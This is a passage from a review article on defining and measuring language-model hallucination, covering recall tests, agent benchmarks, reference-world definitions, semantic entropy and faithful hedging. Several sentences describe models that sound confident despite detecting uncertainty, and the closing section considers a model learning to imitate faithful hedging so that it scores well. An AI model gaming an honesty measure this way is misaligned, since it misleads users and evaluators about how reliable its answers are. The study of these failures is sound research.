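Training can improve recall too. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, but can learn to recall better through reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model's rare correct answers made those answers reliable without adding new knowledge. This works only if the model sometimes produces the correct answer by itself, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

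These results complicate any definition of hallucination based on what a model can reach. The fact behind a wrong answer may be reachable only when thinking is on, so anyone using such a definition has to specify the setting.

### Newer evidence from older models

The newest models in the WikiProfile study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and it included no Claude models. Developers have since released stronger models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, and these may recall more of what they have encoded.

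In a related experiment from October 2026, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave 16 open models from the older Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

The token is also a clue. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it. A control test therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. In four models, the continuation was more confident after the correct token on 60% to 67% of the questions, against 50% expected by chance.

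So the models had some information beyond the clue, but the preference is too weak to show that they knew every answer the token helped them produce. Under the rule that a prompt must add no information, these corrections don't qualify a fact as accessible.

### One fact under two procedures

*HACK* and WikiProfile can disagree about whether a model knows a fact. Suppose three models face questions about Bobby Paterson, with thinking turned off. *HACK* uses six answers to a direct question, and WikiProfile uses eight answers to each of its questions. These are invented scores:

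| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HACK*: direct question | 6/6 | 0/6 | 5/6 |
| WikiProfile: completion | 8/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| WikiProfile: direct questions | 8/8, 8/8 | 0/8, 1/8 | 7/8, 6/8 |
| WikiProfile: reverse questions | 3/8, 2/8 | 0/8, 0/8 | 6/8, 5/8 |
| *HACK* verdict | has the knowledge | lacks the knowledge | set aside |
| WikiProfile verdict | encoded, not known | encoded, not known | encoded and known |

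Model A always names Paterson as the band's bassist, but often fails to name the band when asked about Paterson. *HACK* counts the model as knowing the answer to the first question, while WikiProfile counts the fact as known only if the model can use it in both directions. So if Model A later names the wrong bassist, *HACK* classifies this as an error made despite knowing the answer, but by WikiProfile's definition the model never knew the fact.

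Model B can complete the Wikipedia sentence but almost never answers the questions correctly. *HACK* treats its errors as ignorance, so a developer might add more documents about the band. WikiProfile classifies them as recall failures, so the developer might instead have the model think before answering or train it further. Kim and colleagues would count the knowledge as accessible because Model B named Paterson once.

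Model C passes every WikiProfile question, but *HACK* leaves it out because one of its six answers was wrong. These disagreements come from the rules, so more accurate measurement wouldn't remove them.

### Two facts right, their combination wrong

A model that can state each relevant fact may still fail to use them together. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist and offers two names. Both fit most of the description, but one detail rules out one of them.

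One question gives a description that fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, then adds that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Only Einstein received it, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked the model whether each man had received the prize.

They tested four models without web search, with less and with more thinking. In a further test, they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

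| Model and amount of thinking | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices with both separate answers right | Wrong choices with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 36.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 45.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0% |
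| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 57.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 53.0% | 0% |

In 36% to 80% of the wrong choices, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Gemini's high shares are based on very few errors. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

Hu and colleagues also report that when models made the wrong choice, they answered both separate questions incorrectly at most 5.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because the correct answers to the two questions are always opposite, so a model that knows nothing and says "no" to both will get exactly one right. Claude with more thinking answered exactly one question correctly in 59% of its wrong choices, and many of these could be due to ignorance. A model can also get both right by luck, since a yes-or-no question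 is a much easier test than the four questions in WikiProfile.

The researchers suspected that frequent associations in the training data outweigh the detail that decides the question. General fame doesn't explain the errors, because models made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. An association between a scientist and a particular award or institution might still explain them, but the researchers couldn't check how often such pairs appeared in the training data.

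### Unfaithfulness or weak reasoning?

Hu and colleagues count every wrong choice as a hallucination. Under a definition based on the model's own knowledge, a wrong choice is harder to classify. Choosing Einstein implies that he never won the Nobel Prize. If the model answers that he did when asked directly, its choice conflicts with a fact it can retrieve, which is a reason to call the choice unfaithful.

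But the model never stated that Einstein didn't win the prize. The conflict appears only when a reader combines the choice with the description. If every such conflict counted, most failed deductions would be hallucinations. A model that knows the rules of algebra but concludes from 2x = 8 that x = 3 would be unfaithful to its knowledge, although most people would call this an arithmetic mistake. A definition could include only conflicts one step away from a retrievable fact, but someone would have to decide what counts as a step.

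In the test with supplied profiles, where the awards were in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, so most of the models could do the comparison. Their frequent errors without the profiles look more like a failure to recall the right fact when a question doesn't ask for it directly than an inability to reason. Most of the models also improved with more thinking, but this doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because thinking can improve both recall and reasoning.

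Some other errors in the same study are better described as weak reasoning. Hu and colleagues describe a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The prompt contains the details that decide the answer, so a model that recommends walking has failed to work out what they imply.

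## One definition for every task: naming the reference world, 2025 to 2026

Definitions based on a model's own knowledge need evidence about what its weights contain, and the tests that supply this evidence can disagree. In a paper released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a definition that doesn't need this evidence. They keep the broad meaning of "hallucination", which covers summaries, answers and the actions of software agents, but they ask everyone who uses the word to state what the output should agree with.

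### The parts of the definition

The definition has five parts:

- The reference world, W, is whatever counts as true for the task. It includes possible states of the world, possible histories (such as instructions and earlier messages) and rules about which of these can occur together.
- The view, V, is the part of W that the model can see when it receives an input, x.
- The conflict policy, P, is the rule for which source takes priority when sources disagree.
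- The claims, C(y), are the separate statements that a user can find in an output, y.
- The truth function, T, uses W and P to label each claim true, false or unknown.

An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false:

y hallucinates if T(x, c) = false for some claim c in C(y)

In one example, a news article reports that a company had revenue of $2.1 billion in a quarter, less than the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. A model's summary gives the right revenue but says that the company exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. W is the article, V is the whole article, and P gives the article priority over outside knowledge. The claim about revenue is true and the other two are false, so the summary contains hallucinations.

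Another example involves an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as clicks or commands. A user tells the agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent tries to click a Submit button anyway. W is now the code of the page, and P gives the page priority over the instruction. Because a click doesn't state a claim, a judge has to infer one, in this case that a Submit button exists. That claim is false, so the agent hallucinated.

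Changing the policy can reverse whether a claim counts as a hallucination. This can happen when W contains a magazine article that gives the poet's birthplace as York, a civil register that lists it as Leeds, and a rule that nobody has two birthplaces.

| Conflict policy | "Born in York" | "Born in Leeds" | "Born in Hull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article overrides the register | true | false | false |
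| The register overrides the article | false | true | false |

The 2023 taxonomies had no rule for this conflict. Liu and colleagues don't supply a universal rule either, and they accept that the choice may be subjective when sources disagree. They ask only that researchers state their policy, so readers can see why "York" counted as an error in one test but not in another.

### Agents on web pages and in programs

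Research on agents had already widened the meaning of "hallucination". *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) applies the word to fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of an agent's work. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use it more narrowly, for actions that result from made-up or misread information. Under their definition, opening the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the software is a mistake but not a hallucination. They classify hallucinations by whether the action is unfaithful to the instructions, the task history, or what the agent currently observes.

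In one of their cases, an agent has to notify two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it gives a faulty command and fails to open the chat with Mark. The page still shows Mike's chat, but the agent acts as if Mark's chat were open and sends Mark's information to Mike.

Such runs are hard to repeat, because a small difference early on can change everything that follows. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze recorded runs just before a risky decision, gave every model the same instructions, history and page, and asked for the next action. A language model then judged whether the action was faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. Among the models that completed the whole test, hallucination rates ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers selected moments when hallucination was likely, so these rates don't describe ordinary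 use. The judge also agreed with human labels on only about 76% of 160 sampled cases.

The two definitions classify some actions differently. When an agent understands the page but ignores the instructions it was given, Zhang and colleagues call this a hallucination, while Liu and colleagues call it an instruction-following error.

*MIRAGE-Bench* and the formal definition can also classify invented answers differently. In another frozen run, a colleague asked the agent which department had organised a meeting. The agent had no information about this, but one DeepSeek model answered that it was Engineering. The benchmark's judge counted this as a hallucination. If W contains only what the agent was given, however, the truth function labels the claim unknown, which isn't enough to make it a hallucination under the formal definition.

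### Claims that are unknown, contradictory or misleading

This gap matters because Liu and colleagues present the older definitions as special cases of theirs. In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country with no capital. The model invents a capital and gives it a population of two million. The claim about the capital is false, but they label the claim about the population unknown. If the model had invented only the population, the output would not count as a hallucination under their definition.

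The formula also doesn't count "Leeds-born" as a hallucination in a summary of an article that doesn't mention a birthplace, although the older definitions called this an extrinsic hallucination. A researcher could restore the older result by adding a rule that the article is complete and that anything missing from it is false, but this would label even a correct birthplace false.

Judging claims one at a time can also miss contradictions. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a medical summary that records both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father with colon cancer. At least one statement must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Each claim is unknown by itself, so the formula counts no hallucination unless the judge also extracts the claim that both are true.

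Reiter also describes a basketball report that says one player led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Whether the report contains a hallucination depends on C(y) including the false implication that he played for the Grizzlies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that test designers must decide how to extract claims, and that hedged claims may need separate rules.

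The formula also doesn't account for severity. A false statement that a patient vomited could affect treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably wouldn't. Either error makes the whole summary count as a hallucination. Reiter argues that a system with more hallucinations can be better if fewer of them do damage.

### Building worlds with known answers

A reference world is easiest to specify when researchers build it themselves, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) did with three kinds of environment in *HalluWorld*.

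The first is a gridworld, a simple game in which a character moves between squares. The 33 levels contain keys, doors, rivers that carry objects, and floods that spread with each step. Some notice boards give false information, and the conflict policy gives priority to the player's own observations. Because the software tracks the full state of the game, it can calculate the right answer to each of the 839 questions.

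For the chess questions, the software starts from a puzzle position and plays 14 random moves, so that a model can't rely on having seen the position before. The questions include whether White can capture a certain pawn and whether a given move would leave the king in check. Other questions leave out the board and give only a long list of moves.

The terminal questions use records of GPT-4o-mini attempting 110 software tasks by typing commands. Liu and colleagues chose this older model because it makes more mistakes and leaves a messier record. In one case, a script counted the training examples and saved a model file without doing any training. The question is whether the saved file contains updates from the training data.

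These are the error rates for five of the models. "Reading" means reporting what is in view, and "prediction" means working out causes and effects. The last column covers questions about what the evidence can establish, where the right answer may be "cannot determine".

| Model | Gridworld: all | Gridworld: reading | Gridworld: prediction | Chess: all | Terminal: all | Terminal: limits of evidence |
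|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 5.0% | 0.4% | 25.3% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6.4% | 1.7% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 39.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 5.4% | 47.4% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 10.0% | 29.0% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 47.1% |

The best models rarely misread a gridworld but got about a quarter of the predictions wrong. In the terminal test, GPT-5.5 made most of its errors on questions about the limits of the evidence. Developers have released stronger models since, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact rates.

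Written information sometimes made the models less accurate. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% when a line of chess notation put two pieces on the wrong squares, although the correct board was also in view. Trusting false text can't explain every case, because on one gridworld level Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking made errors on 42.0% of questions when an accurate notice board explained the rules and on 28.4% when there was no notice board.

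Thinking had mixed effects. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on gridworld predictions from 19.7% to 24.0%, perhaps because longer reasoning gave it more chances to invent intermediate steps. In the terminal test, the same model's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% with the most thinking.

Comparisons between thinking models and other models aren't entirely fair, because thinking models could use about 16,000 tokens and the others only 256. Another weakness is that the terminal test's reference answers depend partly on GPT-5.4's reading of the record. GPT-5.4 wrote both the questions and the answers, and also rated which questions were hard and answerable enough to keep. For the gridworlds and chess, software calculates the answers.

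HalluWorld's scoring also departs from the formal definition. When the right answer is "cannot determine", it counts a definite answer as a hallucination, even though the truth of that answer is unknown. This could be defended on the grounds that a definite answer falsely implies that the evidence settles the matter, but then Freedonia's invented population should count as a hallucination too.

### Mistaken beliefs or false statements?

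Under the formula, an output is a hallucination if it contains any false claim. But Liu and colleagues also write that they reserve the word for errors that come from a mistaken picture of the world. They exclude planning errors, in which the model has an accurate picture of the situation but chooses a poor action, and incentive errors, in which it may detect its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. The team's project page, DegenAI Labs' *HalluWorld*, includes both the broad definition and the narrower one, with no explanation of how they fit together.

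The formula and the text conflict when a model knows the right fact but states a wrong one. Suppose a model correctly answers "Leeds" whenever someone asks neutrally, but answers "Hull" under a prompt that rewards a false answer. With the world as the reference, "Hull" is a hallucination under the formula but not under the text, because the model's picture of the world was correct and its incentives caused the error. The errors that Simhi and colleagues provoked in models that knew the answer raise the same problem.

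One way to reconcile the two is to define hallucination by the world that an output implies, whatever the model has stored. Liu and colleagues use this wording themselves. "The poet was born in Hull" then implies a false world whether or not the model has stored the correct birthplace. But an overconfident guess also implies a false world, so this definition would no longer exclude incentive errors. Liu and colleagues say elsewhere that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world can hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it has only partial information.

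The formula is the more practical of the two because applying it doesn't require knowing what a model believes. HalluWorld scores only answers, and Liu and colleagues note that their questions measure stated beliefs and that a model's internal representations may contain more. As with other broad definitions, though, a developer can't tell from the label what caused the error.

### When the model sees nothing

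Liu and colleagues also consider a user who asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and supplies no documents. The model names Haruki Murakami, but Jon Fosse won. They describe V as empty here, though a table in the same paper lists it as the model's parametric memory. The answer is a hallucination either way, because it contradicts W, the official record of the prizes.

So V can help explain an error, but it doesn't change how the error is labeled. A model that finished training before the announcement gets the same label as one that read about Fosse many times. Kim and colleagues would also call a confident "Murakami" a hallucination, but they would classify it by whether some rewording of the prompt produces "Fosse".

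A definition that used a model's accessible knowledge as the reference would produce different verdicts. It would accept "Bradford" from a model that learned it from a mistaken note, and reject a lucky guess of "Leeds" from the same model. The framework could reproduce these verdicts if W contained only what a particular model can retrieve. But each model would then need its own W, and researchers would have to build it using the disputed tests of what a model has stored and can reach.

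### Calibration, retrieval and separate tasks

Some researchers see hallucination mainly as a calibration problem: models guess because developers' tests reward guessing. Liu and colleagues agree that abstention helps but say it can't repair a mistaken picture of the world. If an agent fails to register that a page has a Submit button, it may say it is unsure how to continue, which avoids a false claim but still fails the task. This is a good reason to want more than calibration, but a weaker argument about hallucination itself, because by their own formula the agent that abstains hasn't hallucinated.

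In the framework, retrieval changes V by letting the model see more of W, and Liu and colleagues accept that this substantially reduces errors about facts that documents contain. Others expect better retrieval to solve the problem, but a model can still misread a document or fail to resolve a conflict between two documents, and some answers aren't written anywhere, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

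The chess results support this reply. On yes-or-no questions about a fully visible board, GPT-5.5 was wrong 47.3% of the time without thinking, about the rate expected from guessing, and never with thinking. It already had the information and only needed to work out the answer. The same result makes the label look too broad, since few people would say that a chess player who overlooks a capture is hallucinating.

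A third objection is that a shared definition has little practical use because summaries, factual answers and agents need different engineering. Liu and colleagues answer that a common framework helps predict which remedies will carry over from one task to another. It can also explain why a model might get better at faithful summaries and worse at facts, since the two tests use different reference worlds. HalluWorld gives both sides some support. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking had nearly the same error rate as o3 in the gridworlds, but about twelve times o3's rate in chess. A single hallucination score would have hidden that difference, which is a reason to name the reference world each time. However, developers will still need a chess-specific remedy to fix the chess errors.

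## Hallucination as confident error, 2024 to 2026

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose defining hallucinations as confident errors, or "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification". They treat a properly hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. If a poet was not born in Hull, a model that answers "The poet was born in Hull" hallucinates under this definition, but one that answers "I'm not sure, but perhaps Hull" does not. Only the second answer gives the reader a reason to check it. Kim and colleagues also keep expressed uncertainty separate from hallucination.

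The proposal concerns factual questions with clear answers, which the model answers from memory. It excludes contradictions of a supplied text and errors of reasoning. Yona and colleagues call the errors it covers "extrinsic hallucinations", meaning false statements about the world. This definition differs from both the older sense of the term and the one from 2025.

Whether a hedge is appropriate depends on how uncertain the model is, so the definition requires some way to measure uncertainty.

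### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured it by asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking how much the meaning of the answers varied:

1. **Sample answers.** Ask the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. **Group them by meaning.** Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model judges this. "Leeds" and "The poet was born in Leeds" belong together.
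3. **Compute the entropy over the groups.** If p is the probability of a group, then

semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × ln p)

The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the group's share of the sampled answers works about as well.

Suppose a model names Leeds six times, Hull three times and York once:

| Group | Answers | p | −p × ln p |
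|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Hull | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| York | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | | | 0.90 |

The result would be 0 if all ten answers named the same town, and 2.30 if they named ten different towns. Grouping matters because all ten answers might name Leeds in different words. Counting each wording as a separate answer would then give 2.30 instead of 0.

The grouping sometimes goes wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" and "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

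Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over wordings scored 0.69 and P(True) scored 0.70. But a model that wrongly answers "Hull" all ten times has a semantic entropy of 0, so the method can't detect the error.

### Calibration and discrimination

Yona and colleagues argue that scores like 0.79 are too low for a model to avoid errors by abstaining. They distinguish calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, from discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

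In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Conversely, a model that gave 0.2 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one would have perfect discrimination but terrible calibration.

A model that abstains to avoid errors needs discrimination, because it has to pick out the particular answers that are wrong. In the research that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. To show what this costs, they simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. They then raised the confidence required for an answer until only 5% of all questions received a wrong one. Per 100 questions, the result is:

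| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Answer only above the threshold | 36 | 5 | 59 |

The stricter rule discards 52% of the right answers, and 5 of the 41 remaining answers are still wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, the same reduction in errors would discard about 28% of the right answers. That share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

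These figures come from invented data, and the exact loss depends on both the AUROC and how the confidence scores overlap. The 0.70 to 0.85 range comes largely from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and newer models may discriminate better.

Yona and colleagues also conjecture that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts, and that models have improved little at distinguishing the facts they have stored from those they haven't. If so, a developer who wants fewer confident errors today has to give up many correct answers, which most developers are unwilling to do.

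### Matching words to confidence

They propose that the model give its answer and say how sure it is. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, about 40 will be wrong. If it abstains on all of them, it avoids those errors but loses about 60 right answers. If it instead gives each answer with a hedge that matches its confidence, it keeps the right answers, and the errors no longer count as hallucinations. The user still can't tell which answers are wrong, but has a reason to check.

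If a model hedged every answer, the user would learn nothing from any single hedge. Yona and colleagues therefore ask for faithful uncertainty, meaning that the uncertainty a model expresses should match its intrinsic uncertainty. They define intrinsic uncertainty as how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, so it depends on how much the model's answers vary, whether or not any of them is true.

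The idea and the measurement come from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. For a short answer that makes one claim, they proceed as follows:

1. Ask the question 20 more times. The model's confidence is the share of the new answers that don't contradict the original one.
2. Estimate the answer's decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give to the claim judging only by its wording. A language model makes this estimate. Its ratings generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely".
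3. Compare the two numbers:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

For a longer reply, they average the gap over all its claims. A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's confidence exactly.

Suppose Model A would answer Leeds 60% of the time, Hull 30% and York 10%, while Model B always answers Hull. The decisiveness scores here are invented:

| Answer | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness | True? | Confident error? |
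|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: "Leeds." | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Model A: "Hull." | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Model A: "I'm not sure, but perhaps Hull." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | no | no |
| Model B: "Hull." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | no | yes |

Model B's answer faithfully reflects its state, since the answer sounds certain and the model would give it every time. Yona and colleagues nevertheless call the answer a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one". They describe such errors as honest mistakes that only more knowledge can correct. That may be too narrow, because Simhi and colleagues found that models can also be certain of a wrong answer when they have stored the right one.

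Their definition therefore adds a condition to factual error. Someone must first establish from a source outside the model that the poet was not born in Hull, and then check how the model worded its answer. Under this definition, a model can have fewer hallucinations than factual errors, but not more. If the definition were unfaithful uncertainty alone, Model A's flat "Leeds" would be a fault even though it is true, and Model B's "Hull" would be acceptable.

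The word "appropriate" also leaves some cases open. If Model A said "Probably Hull", a reader might take the claim to be 70% likely, although the model's confidence is only 30%. The faithfulness score would be 0.6. The hedge is much too weak, but the definition doesn't say how weak a hedge must be for an error to count as a hallucination.

### How faithfully models hedge

A simple average of faithfulness scores would be high for a model that always sounds certain and usually is, so the 2024 study by Yona and colleagues gave equal weight to each level of confidence. On that scale, a model scores 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence. Five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because none of them hedged. When the researchers told the models to hedge if they were unsure, the best score was 0.70. The models often misplaced the hedges, adding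 them to answers they would have repeated.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in *MetaFaith* and found the same weakness. They then wrote prompts that told models to reflect on their confidence and express it in their answers, which improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Existing methods for making confidence match accuracy did little for faithfulness and sometimes reduced it. They can reduce it because a model can learn to sound doubtful on subjects where it is often wrong, even when it would give the same wrong answer every time.

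Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used hedges consistently enough for a user to learn what a model's "probably" means, even if people use the word differently. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in other sentences with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. A user who learned what "probably" meant in a model's answers about history therefore could not safely apply that to its answers about medicine. Different phrases also tended to have similar averages.

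Both halves of the faithfulness score are open to question. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) argue in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that people's understanding of hedges is vague and varies between languages, so a single number for decisiveness hides disagreement among readers.

Intrinsic confidence is even harder to measure. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated it in three ways for models that reason at length before answering. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from hidden states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from resampled reasoning steps, but the model answered 11% of the questions correctly. Some of the difference between the estimates may only reflect the methods' different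 scales, but Gani and colleagues found that the methods also disagreed substantially about the same pieces of reasoning.

This weakens one argument for the proposal. Yona and colleagues say that faithful uncertainty is achievable in principle because the model only has to match its words to its own state, which requires no knowledge of the world. That is true, but researchers first have to agree on how to measure that state.

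### Does uncertainty reveal hallucinations?

A hedge that faithfully reflects a model's uncertainty helps users most if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. Agnimo and colleagues tested how far this holds by comparing 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets. One dataset, RAGTruth, contains replies based on supplied documents, and people marked the passages that the documents contradicted or did not support. The other three were the HalluLens tests, which cover short questions, long replies and prompts about invented things.

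The association was often weak and varied by task. Every family of scores did better than chance on the short questions, but most were close to chance on RAGTruth. A plausible reason is that a model can add the same unsupported detail to a summary every time, so its summaries agree with each other but not with the document.

No score was reliable in every setting. When the researchers kept the same model but changed the dataset, the rankings of the scores hardly agreed, with average rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.13, so how well a score did on one task did little to predict how well it would do on another.

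For one model on RAGTruth, the best predictor of hallucination was reply length, with an AUROC of 0.75. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of replies and 85% of the longest fifth. Longer replies contain more statements that could be unsupported, so this is probably weak evidence about uncertainty. Among replies of similar length, length barely predicted hallucination.

The three models were Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2, all small and several years old. The researchers chose them because RAGTruth's human labels apply only to particular replies from particular models. Larger or newer models could show a stronger association. A model can report its uncertainty accurately even if that uncertainty is a poor guide to the truth, so the results don't rule out faithful uncertainty. They suggest that on some tasks, even a model that reported its uncertainty accurately would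 make many false or unsupported statements without a hedge.

### A behavioural measure of epistemic honesty

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, September 2026) presents a measure that uses only what models write, not their intrinsic uncertainty. The test has 3,000 questions that models should mostly be unable to answer. A quarter ask about invented people, places and ideas, a quarter about events after the models' training, and a quarter about very obscure facts. The rest ask for a value that the researchers blacked out in a supplied document.

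A program labels each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer or an unqualified wrong answer. The model then states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The labels and the stated confidence give three scores:

- **Restraint** is the share of replies that abstain or hedge.
- **Avoidance** is 1 minus the share of replies that are wrong and unqualified.
- **Calibration** is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, for unqualified answers only.

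Epistemic Honesty Quotient = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration

The weights express a judgement that unqualified false statements do the most harm. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance | Calibration | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
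| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Subtracting avoidance from 1 gives the rate of confident errors, which is 16% for Claude 5 Sonnet and 65% for GPT-4o mini. These rates are for models running without extended reasoning on questions chosen to be unanswerable or very hard. The table also shows that a model can hold back less often than another and still be better calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini rarely held back, but its stated confidence was a better guide to its accuracy than Claude 4.5 Haiku's was, even though Haiku held back most.

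A model that refused every question would score perfectly on restraint and avoidance. To check for this, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing values in 259 documents and asked the questions again. The models answered 99.2% of them correctly, so they weren't refusing every question about a document. The researchers didn't run this check on the other three kinds of question.

The program's labels are a bigger problem. Two people independently labelled 560 of the replies, and their labels showed that the program recognised hedges poorly and understated restraint by about 14 percentage points. It understated restraint less for Claude models than for the others, although the four Claude models also came first under the human labels. Any count of confident errors depends on recognising hedges, so these mistakes affect the measured hallucination rate.

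"Honesty" also means something different here than in the MASK test. A model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as honest in MASK, but here that answer lowers its honesty score.

### Objections to the proposal

Developers may worry that users prefer decisive answers and see constant hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't apply to creative work, and that a hedge can be limited to one date or one line of code in a long reply. The *MetaFaith* experiments offer some support, since human judges preferred the new answers 83% of the time. But the judges compared them with answers to a simpler instruction to express uncertainty. The result shows that people prefer well-placed hedges to badly placed ones, but not whether they prefer hedged answers to confident ones.

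Researchers who study probes may object that models already encode which answers are true, so better probes could find the errors and make hedging less necessary. Yona and colleagues welcome that work but doubt that one signal for truth covers the enormous number of obscure facts, because probes transfer poorly to new material. They argue that confidence signals are usable now. Their doubt is reasonable, but in the hidden-knowledge experiments, models' hidden states contained information that their outputs did not reveal, so future probes may exceed present AUROC scores. Even a very good probe would change only how often models make confident errors, not the definition of hallucination.

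Yona and colleagues argue that even a model that can search the web needs a sense of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how much to trust a document that contradicts its memory. Otherwise it will waste searches on facts it has stored and fail to search when it is guessing.

The most difficult objection, which they raise themselves, is that a model could learn to imitate faithful hedging, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Asked where a minor poet was born, it would say "perhaps Leeds" even if it had learned the birthplace well and gave the same answer every time. The faithfulness score would penalise that answer, but models usually are uncertain about obscure people, so the imitation would score well on most questions.

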